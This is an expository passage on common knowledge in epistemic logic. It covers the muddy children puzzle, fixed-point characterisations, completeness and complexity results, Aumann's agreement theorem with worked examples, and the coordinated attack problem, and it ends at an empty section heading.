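With three muddy children, Alice's argument needs no more than the third level of mutual knowledge of p, which is weaker than common knowledge. She supposes that she is clean, and that Bob, in that case, would suppose he was clean too. Charlie would then see no mud and would say "yes" to the first question only if he knew p. So Alice has to know that Bob knows that Charlie knows p. This statement is part of the third level, the first level that the children lack before their father speaks.

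Fagin and colleagues describe a case between telling the children privately and telling them all together. The father takes each child aside, but each child has secretly planted a microphone on all the others. Now everyone knows that everyone has heard him, but p is still not common knowledge. Two muddy children could solve the puzzle this way, because Alice knows that Bob knows p, so she learns from his first "no" that she is muddy. Three could not, because Alice does not know that Bob overheard what the father told Charlie. If each child also secretly discovered all the other microphones, three muddy children could solve the puzzle, but four could not.

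Halpern and Moses observe that k levels of mutual knowledge of p are enough for k muddy children, but k − 1 are not. A hundred muddy children can all answer "yes" to question 100 if they have a hundred levels, but with only ninety-nine they answer "no" forever. So for every k, some task needs the k-th level, though each task of this kind needs only finitely many levels. No finite number of levels is enough for the coordinated attack problem.

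## Common knowledge as a fixed point: proving it and computing it

If a task needs every level of mutual knowledge, checking the levels one at a time can never show that a group is ready for it. A proof has to use a finite statement equivalent to all the levels together. Logicians often define common knowledge with the equation X = E(p and X), which leads to such a statement.

C p is one solution of this equation. C p holds at a state s when p is true at every state reachable from s. Each path from s takes one step to some state t and then either stops or continues. So C p holds at s exactly when p and C p both hold at every such t, since p covers the paths that stop at t and C p covers the paths that continue. In symbols, C p = E(p and C p). Halpern and Moses call this the fixed point axiom, because putting C p into "everyone knows p and ..." gives C p back.

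The infinite list satisfies the same equation, C p = E(p and C p). Everyone knows a conjunction exactly when everyone knows each part of it, so E(p and C p) is equivalent to the conjunction of E p, E(E p), E(E^2 p) and so on, which is the original list.

### Why common knowledge is the largest solution

The equation usually has several solutions. In the Anne and Bill example, let p be "the numbers differ by one", which is true in every state. One solution is "Anne's number is even". When her number is even, both players know this and also know p. When it is odd, neither can know that it is even. "Anne's number is odd" is a solution for the same reason.

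"True" is a solution too, since everyone always knows the rule. "False" is a solution whatever p is, because nobody can know a falsehood, which makes E(p and false) false. It is the least solution because it holds in no states.

Common knowledge is the greatest solution, the one that holds in the most states. Suppose a solution X holds at s. Then p and X both hold at every state one step from s. Since X holds at those states, p and X also hold at every state two steps from s, and so on. So p holds throughout the component, and C p holds at s. Every solution therefore implies C p. In the example, C p is "true", and the smaller solutions add a condition on Anne's number that is irrelevant to whether the players have common knowledge of the rule.

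Halpern and Moses also describe how to approach the greatest solution step by step. The procedure starts with "true" in place of X and repeatedly applies "everyone knows p and ...". The first result is E p, the second is E p together with E^2 p, and each further step adds a level. The levels of mutual knowledge therefore approximate C p from above. Starting with "false" gives "false" at every step.

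### One fact to learn, and a rule for proving it

The equation helps with Clark and Marshall's paradox, in which a speaker seems to have to check infinitely many levels in a few seconds. Halpern and Moses show that C p holds exactly when any one member of the group knows "p and C p". If C p holds, every member knows this by the equation. Conversely, if one member knows "p and C p", then C p is true, because only truths can be known. So each member can come to know C p in one step, as a single fact, and all members come to know it at the same time.

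But the equation does not explain how anyone comes to know C p in the first place. "You have common knowledge once you all know that you have it" is correct and useless as advice. What the members need is some other fact q that they can all recognise. The induction rule states what q has to be like:

> If q implies E(q and p) at every state of the model, then q implies C p at every state.

To prove the rule, suppose q holds at s. By the premise, q and p hold at every state one step away. If q and p hold at every state k steps away, then by the premise they also hold at every state k + 1 steps away. So p holds at every reachable state, and C p holds at s. Fagin and colleagues point out that this proof does not require the links to form partitions, so the rule also works for belief.

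For example, let p and q both be "Anne's number is even". When this is true, Anne knows it from her own number. Bill knows it because his number is odd and the two differ by one. So q implies E q, and by the rule q implies C q. This proof doesn't require tracing paths through the infinite chain of states.

The father's announcement to the muddy children fits the same pattern if q is "the father has just told all of us together that at least one child is muddy". The rule explains exactly why recognising this one event gives the children every level of knowledge at once.

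The premise must hold at every state, or at least at every reachable one. The rule does not apply to "nobody has 0" at (4,3), even though the sentence is true there and both players know it, because at (2,1) it is true and Bill does not know it. In practice, a claim of common knowledge is most likely to go wrong when people check that everyone noticed the announcement in the actual situation but forget to check the situations that others might have in mind.

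We can also use the rule to prove that whatever is common knowledge is commonly known to be so. By the fixed point axiom, C p implies E(C p). If we take C p both as q and as the fact to be shown common knowledge, it follows that C p implies C C p. The proof does not assume that individual agents know what they know. *Completeness and Complexity*, the third chapter of the book by Fagin and colleagues, includes it as an exercise. The corresponding law for ignorance does depend on the individual agents, because if they can fail to know that they do not know something, a fact may fail to be common knowledge without this being common knowledge.

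### Self-evident events

Game theorists and economists usually work with events instead of sentences. An event is a set of states, such as the set of all states in which the lecturer is late. Agent i knows an event at a state if the event contains the whole of i's cell at that state. An event is self-evident to a group if every member knows it whenever it occurs. Equivalently, no member has a cell that lies partly inside the event and partly outside it.

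The solutions of X = E(p and X) are exactly the self-evident events inside p. Any union of self-evident events is self-evident, so there is always a largest solution, which is C p. To show that p is common knowledge at a state, it is enough to find one self-evident event that contains the state and lies inside p.

In the text-message story, "the lecturer will be late" is the event {α, β, γ}. Ann knows it whenever it occurs. Ben does not know it at γ, because his cell {γ, δ} includes δ, which is outside the event. The smaller event {α, β} is self-evident to Ben but not to Ann, because it splits her cell {α, β, γ}. The only self-evident event inside {α, β, γ} is the empty one, so the lecturer's lateness is not common knowledge in any state.

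In 1976, Aumann defined common knowledge using the meet of the agents' partitions, which is the finest partition that is coarser than every agent's own. To form it, we merge the agents' cells wherever they overlap, until no agent's cell crosses a boundary. The cells of the meet are the components of the graph. Fagin and colleagues note that we can then test for common knowledge by checking whether one set lies inside another, without intersecting infinitely many levels.

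### When the two definitions separate

The infinite list and the greatest solution agree, even in infinite models, because E distributes over infinite conjunctions. If everyone knows each of infinitely many facts, then all of those facts hold in every state that any member considers possible, so everyone knows their conjunction.

Other operators may lack this property. One example is "there is a move to a position where X holds", used in place of "everyone knows X". In some games, the opening position offers one line of play that lasts one move, another that lasts two, and so on without limit, but none that lasts forever. For every n, the player can make n moves, so the whole infinite list of conditions is true at the start. But the greatest solution of the equation is "play can go on forever", which is false because every line of play ends.

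Halpern and Moses find the same gap when they replace "everyone knows" with "everyone will know at some time". They call the missing property downward continuity. Without it, we can still reach the greatest solution by applying the operator to the limit of the infinite list and continuing from there. In the game, one more application eliminates the opening position, because every first move leads to a position from which play can last only a bounded number of moves.

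For knowledge, the agreement between the two definitions depends on the idealisation that agents know whatever follows from what they know. Halpern and Moses also consider a looser notion, in which a processor's knowledge is any collection of true sentences that depends only on its history. They then define C p by the fixed-point equation. Despite the apparent circularity, we can check whether C p holds by looking for the sentence "p and C p" in each processor's collection. A collection might contain p, E p, E^2 p and all the rest without containing "p and C p", or contain "p and C p" without containing p separately. So under this notion, neither definition implies the other.

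In *Three Views of Common Knowledge* (1988), Jon Barwise compared the infinite list, the fixed point, and a shared environment such as Clark and Marshall's copresence, and concluded that no two are equivalent. He argued that the assumptions that make the list equal to the fixed point are false of people's knowledge, though more plausible for the weaker notion of having information. He thought the fixed point was the best analysis of what common knowledge is, and that the shared environment helps explain how people use it.

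Barwise's distinction disappears in models made of states and cells, because the list and the fixed point pick out the same states. It matters for real people, who can recognise that something is out in the open between them without ever having formed a thought with seven nested clauses. On the fixed-point account, they may still have common knowledge.

### What no finite set of levels can express

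Let p be "nobody has 0". The statements E p, E^2 p, E^3 p and so on, together with "p is not common knowledge", cannot all be true at the same state, because the E statements together are equivalent to C p. But any finite subset of these statements can be true at some state. If m is the highest level in the subset, choose a state on Anne and Bill's chain where the smaller number is m + 1. They have exactly m levels of mutual knowledge of p there, and no common knowledge of it.

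A logic is compact if a set of statements has a model whenever every finite subset of it has one. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is compact. The logic of knowledge with only K_i and E for a finite group is also compact, but it stops being compact when C is added.

So first-order logic cannot define common knowledge in terms of states and links. It can express each level, since E^k p means that p is true at the end of every path of k links. If it also had a formula for C p, we could use its negation in the set above. Every finite part would still have a model, so by compactness the whole set would have one too, which is impossible. Otto gives the corresponding argument for reachability in general, and adds that no set of first-order axioms is true in exactly the models where an extra relation for each group records which states are reachable.

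Otto reports a theorem by van Benthem, ten Cate and Väänänen that limits which operators could replace C without losing compactness. It concerns logics that cannot distinguish two states when the second player can survive the comparison game forever. Among these, the basic language of operators like K_i is the most expressive one that is compact and meets one further technical condition, relativisation. Any more expressive extension in this class must therefore lack compactness or relativisation, and the extension with C lacks compactness.

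The failure also limits what proofs can do. A proof has finitely many lines, so it uses finitely many premises. A proof of C p from the complete list of levels would therefore use only finitely many of them, and the chain with Anne and Bill shows that no finite number is enough. Humml and Schröder (2023), in *Common Knowledge of Abstract Groups*, give a version with two groups. Their set contains every statement of the form "it is common knowledge in A that it is common knowledge in B that ... p", in any order and of any finite length, plus the statement that p is not common knowledge in the combined group. Again, the statements in any finite part of the set can all be true together, but those in the whole set cannot. They conclude that no system of finite proofs can derive everything that follows from an infinite set of premises.

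### A finite set of axioms is still enough

For single statements the situation is much better. *Completeness and Complexity* proves that a finite set of principles yields every statement about K_i, E and C that is true at all states of all models:

- ordinary propositional logic and the S5 properties of each K_i;
- E p holds exactly when K_i p holds for every member i;
- C p implies E(p and C p);
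- the induction rule.

The third principle is only half of the equation. The other half follows from the induction rule, with E(p and C p) as q.

To prove completeness, one takes any statement that the principles do not refute and builds a model in which it is true. The states of this model are consistent descriptions made from a finite stock of relevant sentences. For a statement of length n, there are at most 2^n states. The difficult step is to show that C p appears in a description whenever p holds at every state reachable from it. Because the model is finite, one can join the descriptions of all the states where C p holds into a single sentence, using "or". Using this sentence as q in the induction rule completes the argument.

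The chapter takes this as a sign that the fixed point is somehow more fundamental than the infinite conjunction. That seems right for proofs, since the axioms don't refer to the list of levels, yet they settle every question about it that can be expressed in a single finite statement.

### Searching a model, and searching for one

In a finite model, we can find where p is common knowledge by a graph search. We first mark every state where p is false. Then we mark every state that some member cannot tell apart from a marked one, and repeat until there is nothing new to mark. C p holds at the states left unmarked. In the four-state model, the search starts at δ, where the lecturer is on time. Ben's cell adds γ, and then Ann's adds α and β. Every state is now marked, so C p holds nowhere.

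The search needs to visit each state and link only once. *Completeness and Complexity* states that checking any formula with C takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the formula. This assumes we can easily read off the links and the basic facts. If the states are chess positions and p is "White can win from here", finding where p is true may be far harder than the search. The model may also be enormous. With 20 muddy children, the cube has 1,048,576 corners.

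Testing satisfiability is harder. Given only a formula, we ask whether it is true at some state of some model. To find out whether a conclusion follows from a specification, we combine the specification with the negation of the conclusion and test whether the result is satisfiable. With the S5 properties, the complexity of the problem is as follows.

| Agents and operators | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
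| One agent | NP-complete |
| Two or more agents, without C | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents, with C | EXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, and EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponential time. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. With one agent, C is the same as K, so it adds nothing. Distributed knowledge does not change the entries either.

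The jump occurs roughly because a formula without C only concerns states reachable in at most as many steps as it has nested operators, so an algorithm can explore one short path at a time and reuse the memory. A formula with C can impose a condition on every reachable state, and the shortest path to a state that matters may be exponentially long. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no program can be fast on every formula with C.

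*Tableau-based decision procedure for the multi-agent epistemic logic* (Goranko and Shkatov, 2008) describes an algorithm that takes exponential time at worst but should usually need much less. It breaks the formula into simpler requirements and builds a graph of states labelled with them. It uses the fixed point axiom to replace C p with K_i(p and C p) for every agent i. The new requirement is longer, so the algorithm has to reuse labels to avoid running forever.

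The algorithm also has to check that each state labelled "not C p" has a path to a state where p is false. "Not C p" becomes "agent i does not know (p and C p)" for some i, which can be satisfied by another state where C p is false. That state can satisfy its own label in the same way, so a graph could have "p" and "not C p" at every state. Those labels satisfy the equation, since "false" is always a solution, but they are wrong, since p would then be common knowledge everywhere.

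### Infinite groups and groups described by a property

All this assumes finitely many agents. Designers of internet software often cannot say in advance how many agents there will be, and economists often model a market as having infinitely many. Halpern and Shore (2018), in *Reasoning About Common Knowledge with Infinitely Many Agents*, keep the definitions of E and C unchanged for infinite groups. But the axiom that equates E p with the conjunction of K_i p for every member can no longer be written, because the conjunction would be infinite and formulas are finite. Even E now breaks compactness. The statements "agent i knows p" for every i, together with "not everyone knows p", cannot all be true, but any finite number of them can, because some agent they don't mention may not know p.

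Halpern and Shore replace the axiom with finite principles. One of them is that if finitely many agents and groups each know p, and together include all of G, then everyone in G knows p. If the only group we can name is the set of all agents, this principle is no use, but the axioms are still complete. A single formula names only finitely many agents, so no formula can express, agent by agent, that infinitely many agents know p.

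Halpern and Shore's test for satisfiability still takes essentially exponential time in the length of the formula, however large the groups are, but it needs answers to some questions about which agents belong to which groups. For example, "Everyone in G knows p, but not everyone in H does" is satisfiable only if H has a member outside G. Other formulas may require checking whether exactly one agent, or some other small number, belongs to one group but to none of several others. Halpern and Shore prove that any algorithm for satisfiability must be able to answer such questions, and that for some ways of specifying infinite groups, no algorithm can answer them.

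Humml and Schröder study groups specified by a description instead of a list of members, as in "doctors agree that smoking is bad for your health". Their operator takes a description such as "doctor" or "parent of a teenager". Common knowledge is again a greatest fixed point, it has a complete set of axioms, and satisfiability is still EXPTIME-complete, under some conditions on the language of descriptions. Translating the descriptions into explicit lists could make a formula exponentially longer, so their method avoids that step.

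The main restriction is that a group must have the same members in every state. The agents may be unsure what doctors know, but not who the doctors are. A group's description also cannot refer to knowledge, as in "everyone who knows about the transfer negotiations". These restrictions exclude many real groups, such as the drivers who know the traffic rules and the processors that have not crashed.

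## Common knowledge of opinions: Aumann's agreement theorem

What two agents have in common knowledge can include each other's opinions. Suppose they started with the same probabilities for everything, have since learned different things, and now give some event different probabilities. Aumann proved in 1976 that this difference cannot be common knowledge between them:

> If two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

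A prior gives each state a probability before anyone learns anything. An agent's posterior for an event A is the prior probability of A given her cell, which is the probability of the part of A inside the cell divided by the probability of the whole cell. The two agents may have quite different information, and neither needs to know what the other has observed. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because he thought it mathematically trivial once one has the right framework.

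### Averaging over the component

Let q₁ and q₂ be the two posteriors, and let P be the component that contains the actual state. No cell crosses the boundary of a component, so P is a union of agent 1's cells. Agent 1's posterior is common knowledge, so it must be q₁ in every one of these cells. Hence p(A and P_j) = q₁ p(P_j) for each such cell P_j, and adding over the cells gives p(A and P) = q₁ p(P). P is also a union of agent 2's cells, so the same argument gives p(A and P) = q₂ p(P). Therefore q₁ = q₂, provided every cell has positive probability.

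Both posteriors equal the probability of A given P. This is what the imaginary agent who knows only the group's common knowledge would say.

P is a cell of the meet of the two partitions. The meet differs from the join, which is the partitions' coarsest common refinement. The join's cells are the intersections of the agents' cells and correspond to distributed knowledge.

### Knowing each other's opinions and still disagreeing

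Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Bob and Carly are interested in the event {3,4}, and the actual state is 1.

| Agent | Cells, with the posterior for {3,4} in each |
|---|---|
| Bob | {1,2,3}: 1/3; {4,5,6}: 1/3; {7,8,9}: 0 |
| Carly | {1,2,3,4}: 1/2; {5,6,7,8}: 0; {9}: 0 |

Bob's posterior is 1/3 and Carly's is 1/2. Bob knows Carly's posterior because she has the same cell at states 1, 2 and 3, the ones he considers possible. Carly knows Bob's because his posterior would be 1/3 at any of the four states she considers possible. So their opinions differ even though they are mutual knowledge.

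The second level fails because of the path 1, 4, 5. At state 1, Carly cannot rule out state 4, and at state 4, Bob could not rule out state 5, where Carly's posterior is 0. So Carly does not know that Bob knows her opinion. The component contains all nine states, so if both opinions were common knowledge, each would have to be 2/9.

More levels of mutual knowledge do not guarantee agreement either. With the same cells but the event {1,5,9}, Bob's posterior is 1/3 everywhere, and Carly's is 1/4 everywhere except at 9, where it is 1. State 9 is four steps from state 1, so at state 1 they have three levels of mutual knowledge of their opinions and still disagree.

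This example extends to n² states if Bob's cells have n states each and Carly's have n + 1, except for her last cell, which has only one. The event contains the first state of each of Carly's cells. At state 1, Bob's posterior is 1/n and Carly's is 1/(n + 1), and they have mutual knowledge of these posteriors to 2n − 3 levels. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, credit John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis with the general 1982 result that no finite level is enough to guarantee agreement. That guarantee therefore needs the whole hierarchy, unlike the muddy children puzzle, where k levels are enough for k children.

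### Talking until they agree

The same 1982 paper showed how agents can get from disagreement to common knowledge. They take turns announcing their current posteriors, without giving reasons, and each updates on what the other said. As with the father's statement to the muddy children, each announcement eliminates the states in which the speaker would have said something else. With the event {3,4} and Bob speaking first, the exchange goes as follows.

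| Speaker | Announces | States it deletes | States that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Carly | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Bob | 1/3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Carly | 1/3 | None | 1, 2, 3 |

Bob's second announcement repeats his first, but it changes Carly's mind. If the state had been 4, Bob would have learned this from her "1/2" and announced 1, since 4 was the only state in his cell {4,5,6} where she would have said "1/2". Because he stays at 1/3, Carly can rule out 4. In Liang's version they speak simultaneously, so Bob announces 1/3 and Carly 1/2 twice before they agree on 1/3.

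With finitely many states, the exchange must end, because each announcement either deletes at least one state or gives no new information. Once neither agent's announcement would delete a state, each agent's posterior is the same in every remaining state. The posteriors are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal. Liang reports that this takes fewer rounds than the total number of cells in the two agents' partitions.

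The exchange may show no sign of progress until it is nearly over. With the event {1,5,9}, Bob and Carly announce 1/3, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/3, 1/3. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that any finite series of opinions strictly between 0 and 1 could be the start of an exchange between perfectly rational agents with a common prior. For example, the two might each say 1/4 twice and then both switch to 3/4. The only thing they cannot do is keep disagreeing after one of them says 0 or 1. So a transcript of continued disagreement does not prove that either person is irrational or that their priors differ.

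### Agreement without pooled information

The agreed opinion can be much worse than what the agents could reach by sharing their evidence. A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that they rolled the same number. Whatever they rolled, both say 1/6, and this is common knowledge from the start. If they told each other their rolls, they would know whether the numbers matched. Such cases are rare because they depend on exact ties. If each face of the dice had a slightly different probability, Alice's opinion would reveal her roll.

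Exchanging opinions can also leave both people more confident than either was at first, which averaging their opinions could not do. In another of the review's examples, a coin favours heads or tails, with equal probability, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. The coin is tossed twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, chosen at random, without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin infers that she saw heads, possibly on a different toss from his, and his probability rises to about 94%. Hers then rises to the same figure.

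Aumann's own example also involves a coin, whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Two people estimate the probability that the next toss will land heads. One has seen a single toss land heads and says 2/3, and the other has seen a single toss land tails and says 1/3. If each knows that the other has seen only one toss, both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, each has to work out how much evidence probably lies behind the other's estimate, since someone who had seen three heads and one tail would also say 2/3. By the theorem, they will still agree if they exchange opinions for long enough, though this could require some difficult inferences.

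### Must rational people share a prior?

Real disagreements rarely look like these exchanges. Anyone listening to a political argument can usually predict the direction of the next reply. If a friend gives a liberal opinion and you reply with a more conservative one, you expect the friend's next opinion to be more liberal than yours. In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson (2015) argues that between rational agents with a common prior, you should not be able to predict the direction of the next disagreement. This holds for a listener who knows only the prior, the partitions and the announcements so far, but not for Bob, who knows from the start that Carly will say 1/2, which is higher than his own 1/3. After Bob's first "1/3", the listener thinks Carly will say 1/2 with probability 4/6 and 0 with probability 2/6, which averages to Bob's 1/3.

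The assumption of a common prior comes from John Harsanyi, who held that people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. The economist Stephen Morris argued against it in 1995 on the grounds that rational people who shared a prior could not openly disagree about anything, yet rational people seem to do so all the time. Aumann had already granted that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. But he replied that such people may suspect each other of systematic biases. They then lack common knowledge that both are reasoning correctly, so the theorem does not apply to them.

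A more basic objection is that probability theory doesn't specify which prior people should start with. Aaronson discusses a reply by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who argue that a truly rational prior should allow for the possibility that you are the other person. Being yourself would then be one more piece of information, so a difference between two people's priors would become a difference in their information. This doesn't seem to settle the dispute, because two people could also have different priors about who they might have been.

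Another defence of the common prior is to treat it as a test of whether a group's present opinions are consistent with one another, rather than as something its members once believed. Yossi Feinberg showed in 2000 that, under certain conditions, a group's beliefs can come from a common prior exactly when no outsider can make a guaranteed profit by betting with its members. Suppose it is common knowledge that Bob gives an event probability 1/3 and Carly gives it 1/2. An outsider can pay Bob 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, and sell Carly an identical ticket for 45 cents. Bob and Carly both expect to gain, and the outsider keeps 5 cents whatever happens. This shows that their opinions are jointly exploitable, but that doesn't seem to give either of them a reason to change their mind.

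Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem (1982) implies that rational agents with a common prior will not trade purely to speculate. As Aaronson explains, this is because an offer to sell you a stock for $50 is evidence that the stock is worth less than that.

### Overlapping cells and doubts about other people's reasoning

The proof adds up probabilities over an agent's cells, which works only if the cells do not overlap. Lederman's thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, shows how this can fail when someone sees imperfectly. An experimenter shows Clarisse one of six equally likely rectangles from a distance. A line joins two rectangles if she cannot tell them apart (sizes in centimetres):

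```
10 × 11                         11.5 × 11
        \                     /
         10.5 × 10.5 ── 11 × 10.5
        /                     \
10 × 10                         11.5 × 10
```

The event is that the rectangle is one of the four at the corners. If Clarisse sees a corner rectangle, she considers two rectangles possible, one of them a corner. If she sees a middle one, she considers four possible, two of them corners. So her probability is always 1/2. Walter has the same prior but cannot see the rectangle, so his probability is always 4/6. Both probabilities are common knowledge, but they differ. Averaging fails because the middle rectangles belong to more of Clarisse's overlapping sets than the corner ones do.

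Clarisse lacks positive introspection. When she sees the 10 × 10 rectangle, she knows it is not 11 × 10.5, but she does not know that she knows this, because for all she knows it is 10.5 × 10.5, in which case she could not rule out 11 × 10.5. The agreement theorem does not require negative introspection, however. Lederman proves it for agents who know only truths and always know what they know, which are the assumptions of Hintikka's weaker logic S4.

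Geanakoplos (2021) objects that partitions describe people like Sherlock Holmes, who notices that a dog did not bark, while most people are more like Dr Watson. They miss what fails to happen, forget things and ignore unwelcome information. The S4 version of the theorem answers only part of this objection, because people who forget or misremember may also have false beliefs.

Agents can commonly believe that they disagree even when neither has a false belief. In another of Lederman's examples, Agent 1 would be certain of β whether the state were α or β, while Agent 2 considers both states possible. If the state is β, neither agent has a false belief, yet they commonly believe that Agent 1 gives β probability 1 and that Agent 2 gives it less, because Agent 2 thinks Agent 1 might be mistaken.

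Doubts about how others reason have the same effect. Arnheim and Diotima have a uniform prior over six states, and the event is {1,6}. Arnheim's information cells are {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, so his posterior is always 1/3. Diotima's are {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. In the first cell, she correctly says 1/2. In the second, she would overrate state 6 and say 1/2 when the correct posterior is 1/4. Suppose the actual state is 1. Both have reasoned correctly from the same prior, and it is common knowledge that he says 1/3 and she says 1/2. But it is not common knowledge that Diotima would have reasoned correctly whatever she had learned. Standard models have this common knowledge built in.

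Aumann defends the partitions against doubts about what other people observe by adding states to the model. This makes the common prior a stronger assumption, because the agents must share a prior over the added states as well. If Ann doubts whether Ben owns a phone, for instance, she and Ben must have started with the same probability that he owns one.

Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, prove a version of the theorem without partitions or a common prior over all the states. Each agent has a list of events she might learn and a set of conditional probabilities for each one. The two agents need to have the same probabilities only for the smallest event that contains the actual state and is on both lists. With partitions, this event is the component, and Aumann's proof uses the prior only there. The agents must also be certain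 of their own probabilities. If an agent would give probability 1 to some part of an event on her list, that part must be on her list too.

Yang and Brandenburger illustrate the last condition with four states, a, b, c and d. Alice and Bob are both certain in advance that the state is d, but it is actually b. Alice learns that the state is in {b,c} and becomes certain of b, while Bob learns that it is in {a,b,c} and becomes certain of c. Their shared prior gave a, b and c probability 0, so it does not determine what either should now believe. It is common certainty that they disagree. The last condition puts {b,c} on Bob's list as well as Alice's, so they would need the same probabilities given {b,c}, which they do not have. Someone who thinks that rational people can interpret the same evidence differently will reject this requirement for the same reason they reject the common prior.

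## Coordinated attack over an unreliable channel

Bob and Carly can reach common knowledge of their opinions by talking because each hears everything the other says, and both know this. When a message might not arrive, the sender cannot be sure what the receiver has learned. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, also known as the two generals' problem.

In Halpern and Moses's version, two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if both attack at the same moment, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no prior plan, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip takes an hour, and a messenger may get lost in the dark or be captured. On this night, every messenger arrives safely. How long will it take the generals to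 coordinate an attack?

Generals who can communicate only over an unreliable channel can never be sure of attacking together. Jim Gray described the problem in his 1978 notes on database systems, and Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, traces it to a 1975 paper that used a different name. Database designers face it because a transaction that involves several computers should take effect on all of them or on none.

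### One level for each messenger

Let p be "General A wants to attack at dawn". A sends a messenger to tell General B, and when the messenger arrives, B knows p. But A doesn't know that B knows p. B would not attack without the message, so A will not attack until he knows that B has it. B therefore sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows p, but B doesn't know that it arrived, and she knows that A will not attack without it. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

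Suppose the generals acknowledge every message they get. We number the states at dawn by how many messages have arrived. In one more state, "no plan", A does not want to attack and sends nothing.

```
no plan ──B── 0 ──A── 1 ──B── 2 ──A── 3 ──B── ...
```

A cannot tell 0 from 1, because in both he has sent one message and heard nothing back. B cannot tell 1 from 2, because in both she has received one message and sent one. Each later link likewise joins two states that differ in whether a particular message arrived, and the sender of that message cannot tell them apart. B cannot tell "no plan" from 0, because she hears nothing in either state.

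The only state where p is false is "no plan", which is k + 1 steps from state k. So after k messages have arrived, the generals have exactly k levels of mutual knowledge of p. The chain of states has the same shape as Anne and Bill's chain of consecutive numbers.

In the muddy children puzzle, k levels of mutual knowledge are enough when k children are muddy. The generals can reach any finite level given enough time, but at every level one of them still has a reason not to attack.

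### Removing the last messenger

Yemini and Cohen proved in 1979 that no protocol works better for the generals than acknowledging every message. Their proof is by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack.

If no messages arrive, B has not heard of any attack, so the generals do not attack together. Suppose k messages are never enough, but the generals attack after k + 1. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had been lost. Since the protocol never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack in that case too. Then k messages are enough, which contradicts the assumption.

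No messenger gets lost in the story, but this argument depends on what would happen on a night when one does. The protocol has to work on those nights too, and the generals cannot tell which kind of night they are having. Yemini and Cohen remarked that such proofs were cumbersome without better formal tools. Halpern and Moses supplied some and gave a two-step proof that explains the impossibility in terms of common knowledge.

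### Acting together requires common knowledge

The first step is to show that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. A protocol is correct here if neither general ever attacks alone and neither attacks when no messages arrive. Each general's actions depend only on his or her history, including any clock readings.

Suppose both generals are attacking at some point. A also attacks at every point where he has the same history, and because the protocol is correct, B attacks at those points too. So A knows that both are attacking, and by the same reasoning, so does B. Thus, at every point of the system where both generals are attacking, everyone knows that they are. By the induction rule, it is also common knowledge at those points that both are attacking.

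This step does not depend on how the generals communicate. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) state it for any group in *Common knowledge revisited*. Suppose each agent has an event that depends only on that agent's local state, such as performing an action. If these events always occur at the same points, they are perfectly coordinated, and whenever they occur, it is common knowledge that they are occurring. Examples of perfectly coordinated events are shaking hands and the ticking of a clock that everyone can see.

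Common knowledge also requires coordination, because when a fact becomes common knowledge, all members of the group simultaneously come to know that it is common knowledge. A messenger's arrival doesn't bring about such a change, because it affects only the receiver's history. Even if messengers happen to reach both camps at the same time, neither general knows that the other's messenger has arrived.

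### From every message delivered to none

The second step concerns systems in which communication is not guaranteed. Halpern and Moses define these by two conditions:

- At any time, it is possible that no message will ever arrive again.
- An agent who has received nothing for a while cannot rule out that nobody else has received anything in that time either.

They prove the following theorem for any group with at least two members:

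If two runs have the same initial states and clock readings, and no message has arrived by time t in one of them, then exactly the same facts are common knowledge in both at time t.

A fact is common knowledge either everywhere in a component or nowhere in it, so we only need to find a path between the two runs at time t. When the last message before t arrives, some agent other than its receiver gets nothing from then until t. By the second condition, this agent cannot tell the actual run from one in which that message did not arrive. That run has at least one fewer delivered message, and we can repeat the step until no delivered messages are left.

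For example, suppose three messages arrive, the first and third from A and the second from B. The path below lists the messages that arrive in each run.

```
A→B, B→A, A→B ──A── A→B, B→A ──B── A→B ──A── none
```

In a run where no messages arrive, the generals do not attack, so it is not common knowledge that they are attacking. By the theorem, it is not common knowledge in any other run either. The first step showed that they need this common knowledge to attack, so under any correct protocol neither general ever attacks, however many messengers arrive.

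Aspnes uses the same kind of path without mentioning knowledge. Each general has an input, 1 for attack or 0 for retreat, and must output 1 or 0 after a fixed number of rounds. The two outputs must always match. If both inputs are the same and every message arrives, the outputs must equal the inputs.

We start with the run where both inputs are 1 and every message arrives. We delete the messages one at a time, starting from the last round, then change the inputs to 0 one at a time, and then restore the messages one at a time. At each step, at least one general notices no difference and gives the same output, so the other must too. The output therefore stays at 1 along the whole path, but at the end both inputs are 0 and every message arrives, so it should be 0. If both generals send a message in each of ten rounds, the path has 20 + 2 + 20 = 42 steps.

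In this version, the generals need not stay in camp when no messages arrive, as long as they both do the same thing.

### What the generals can still do

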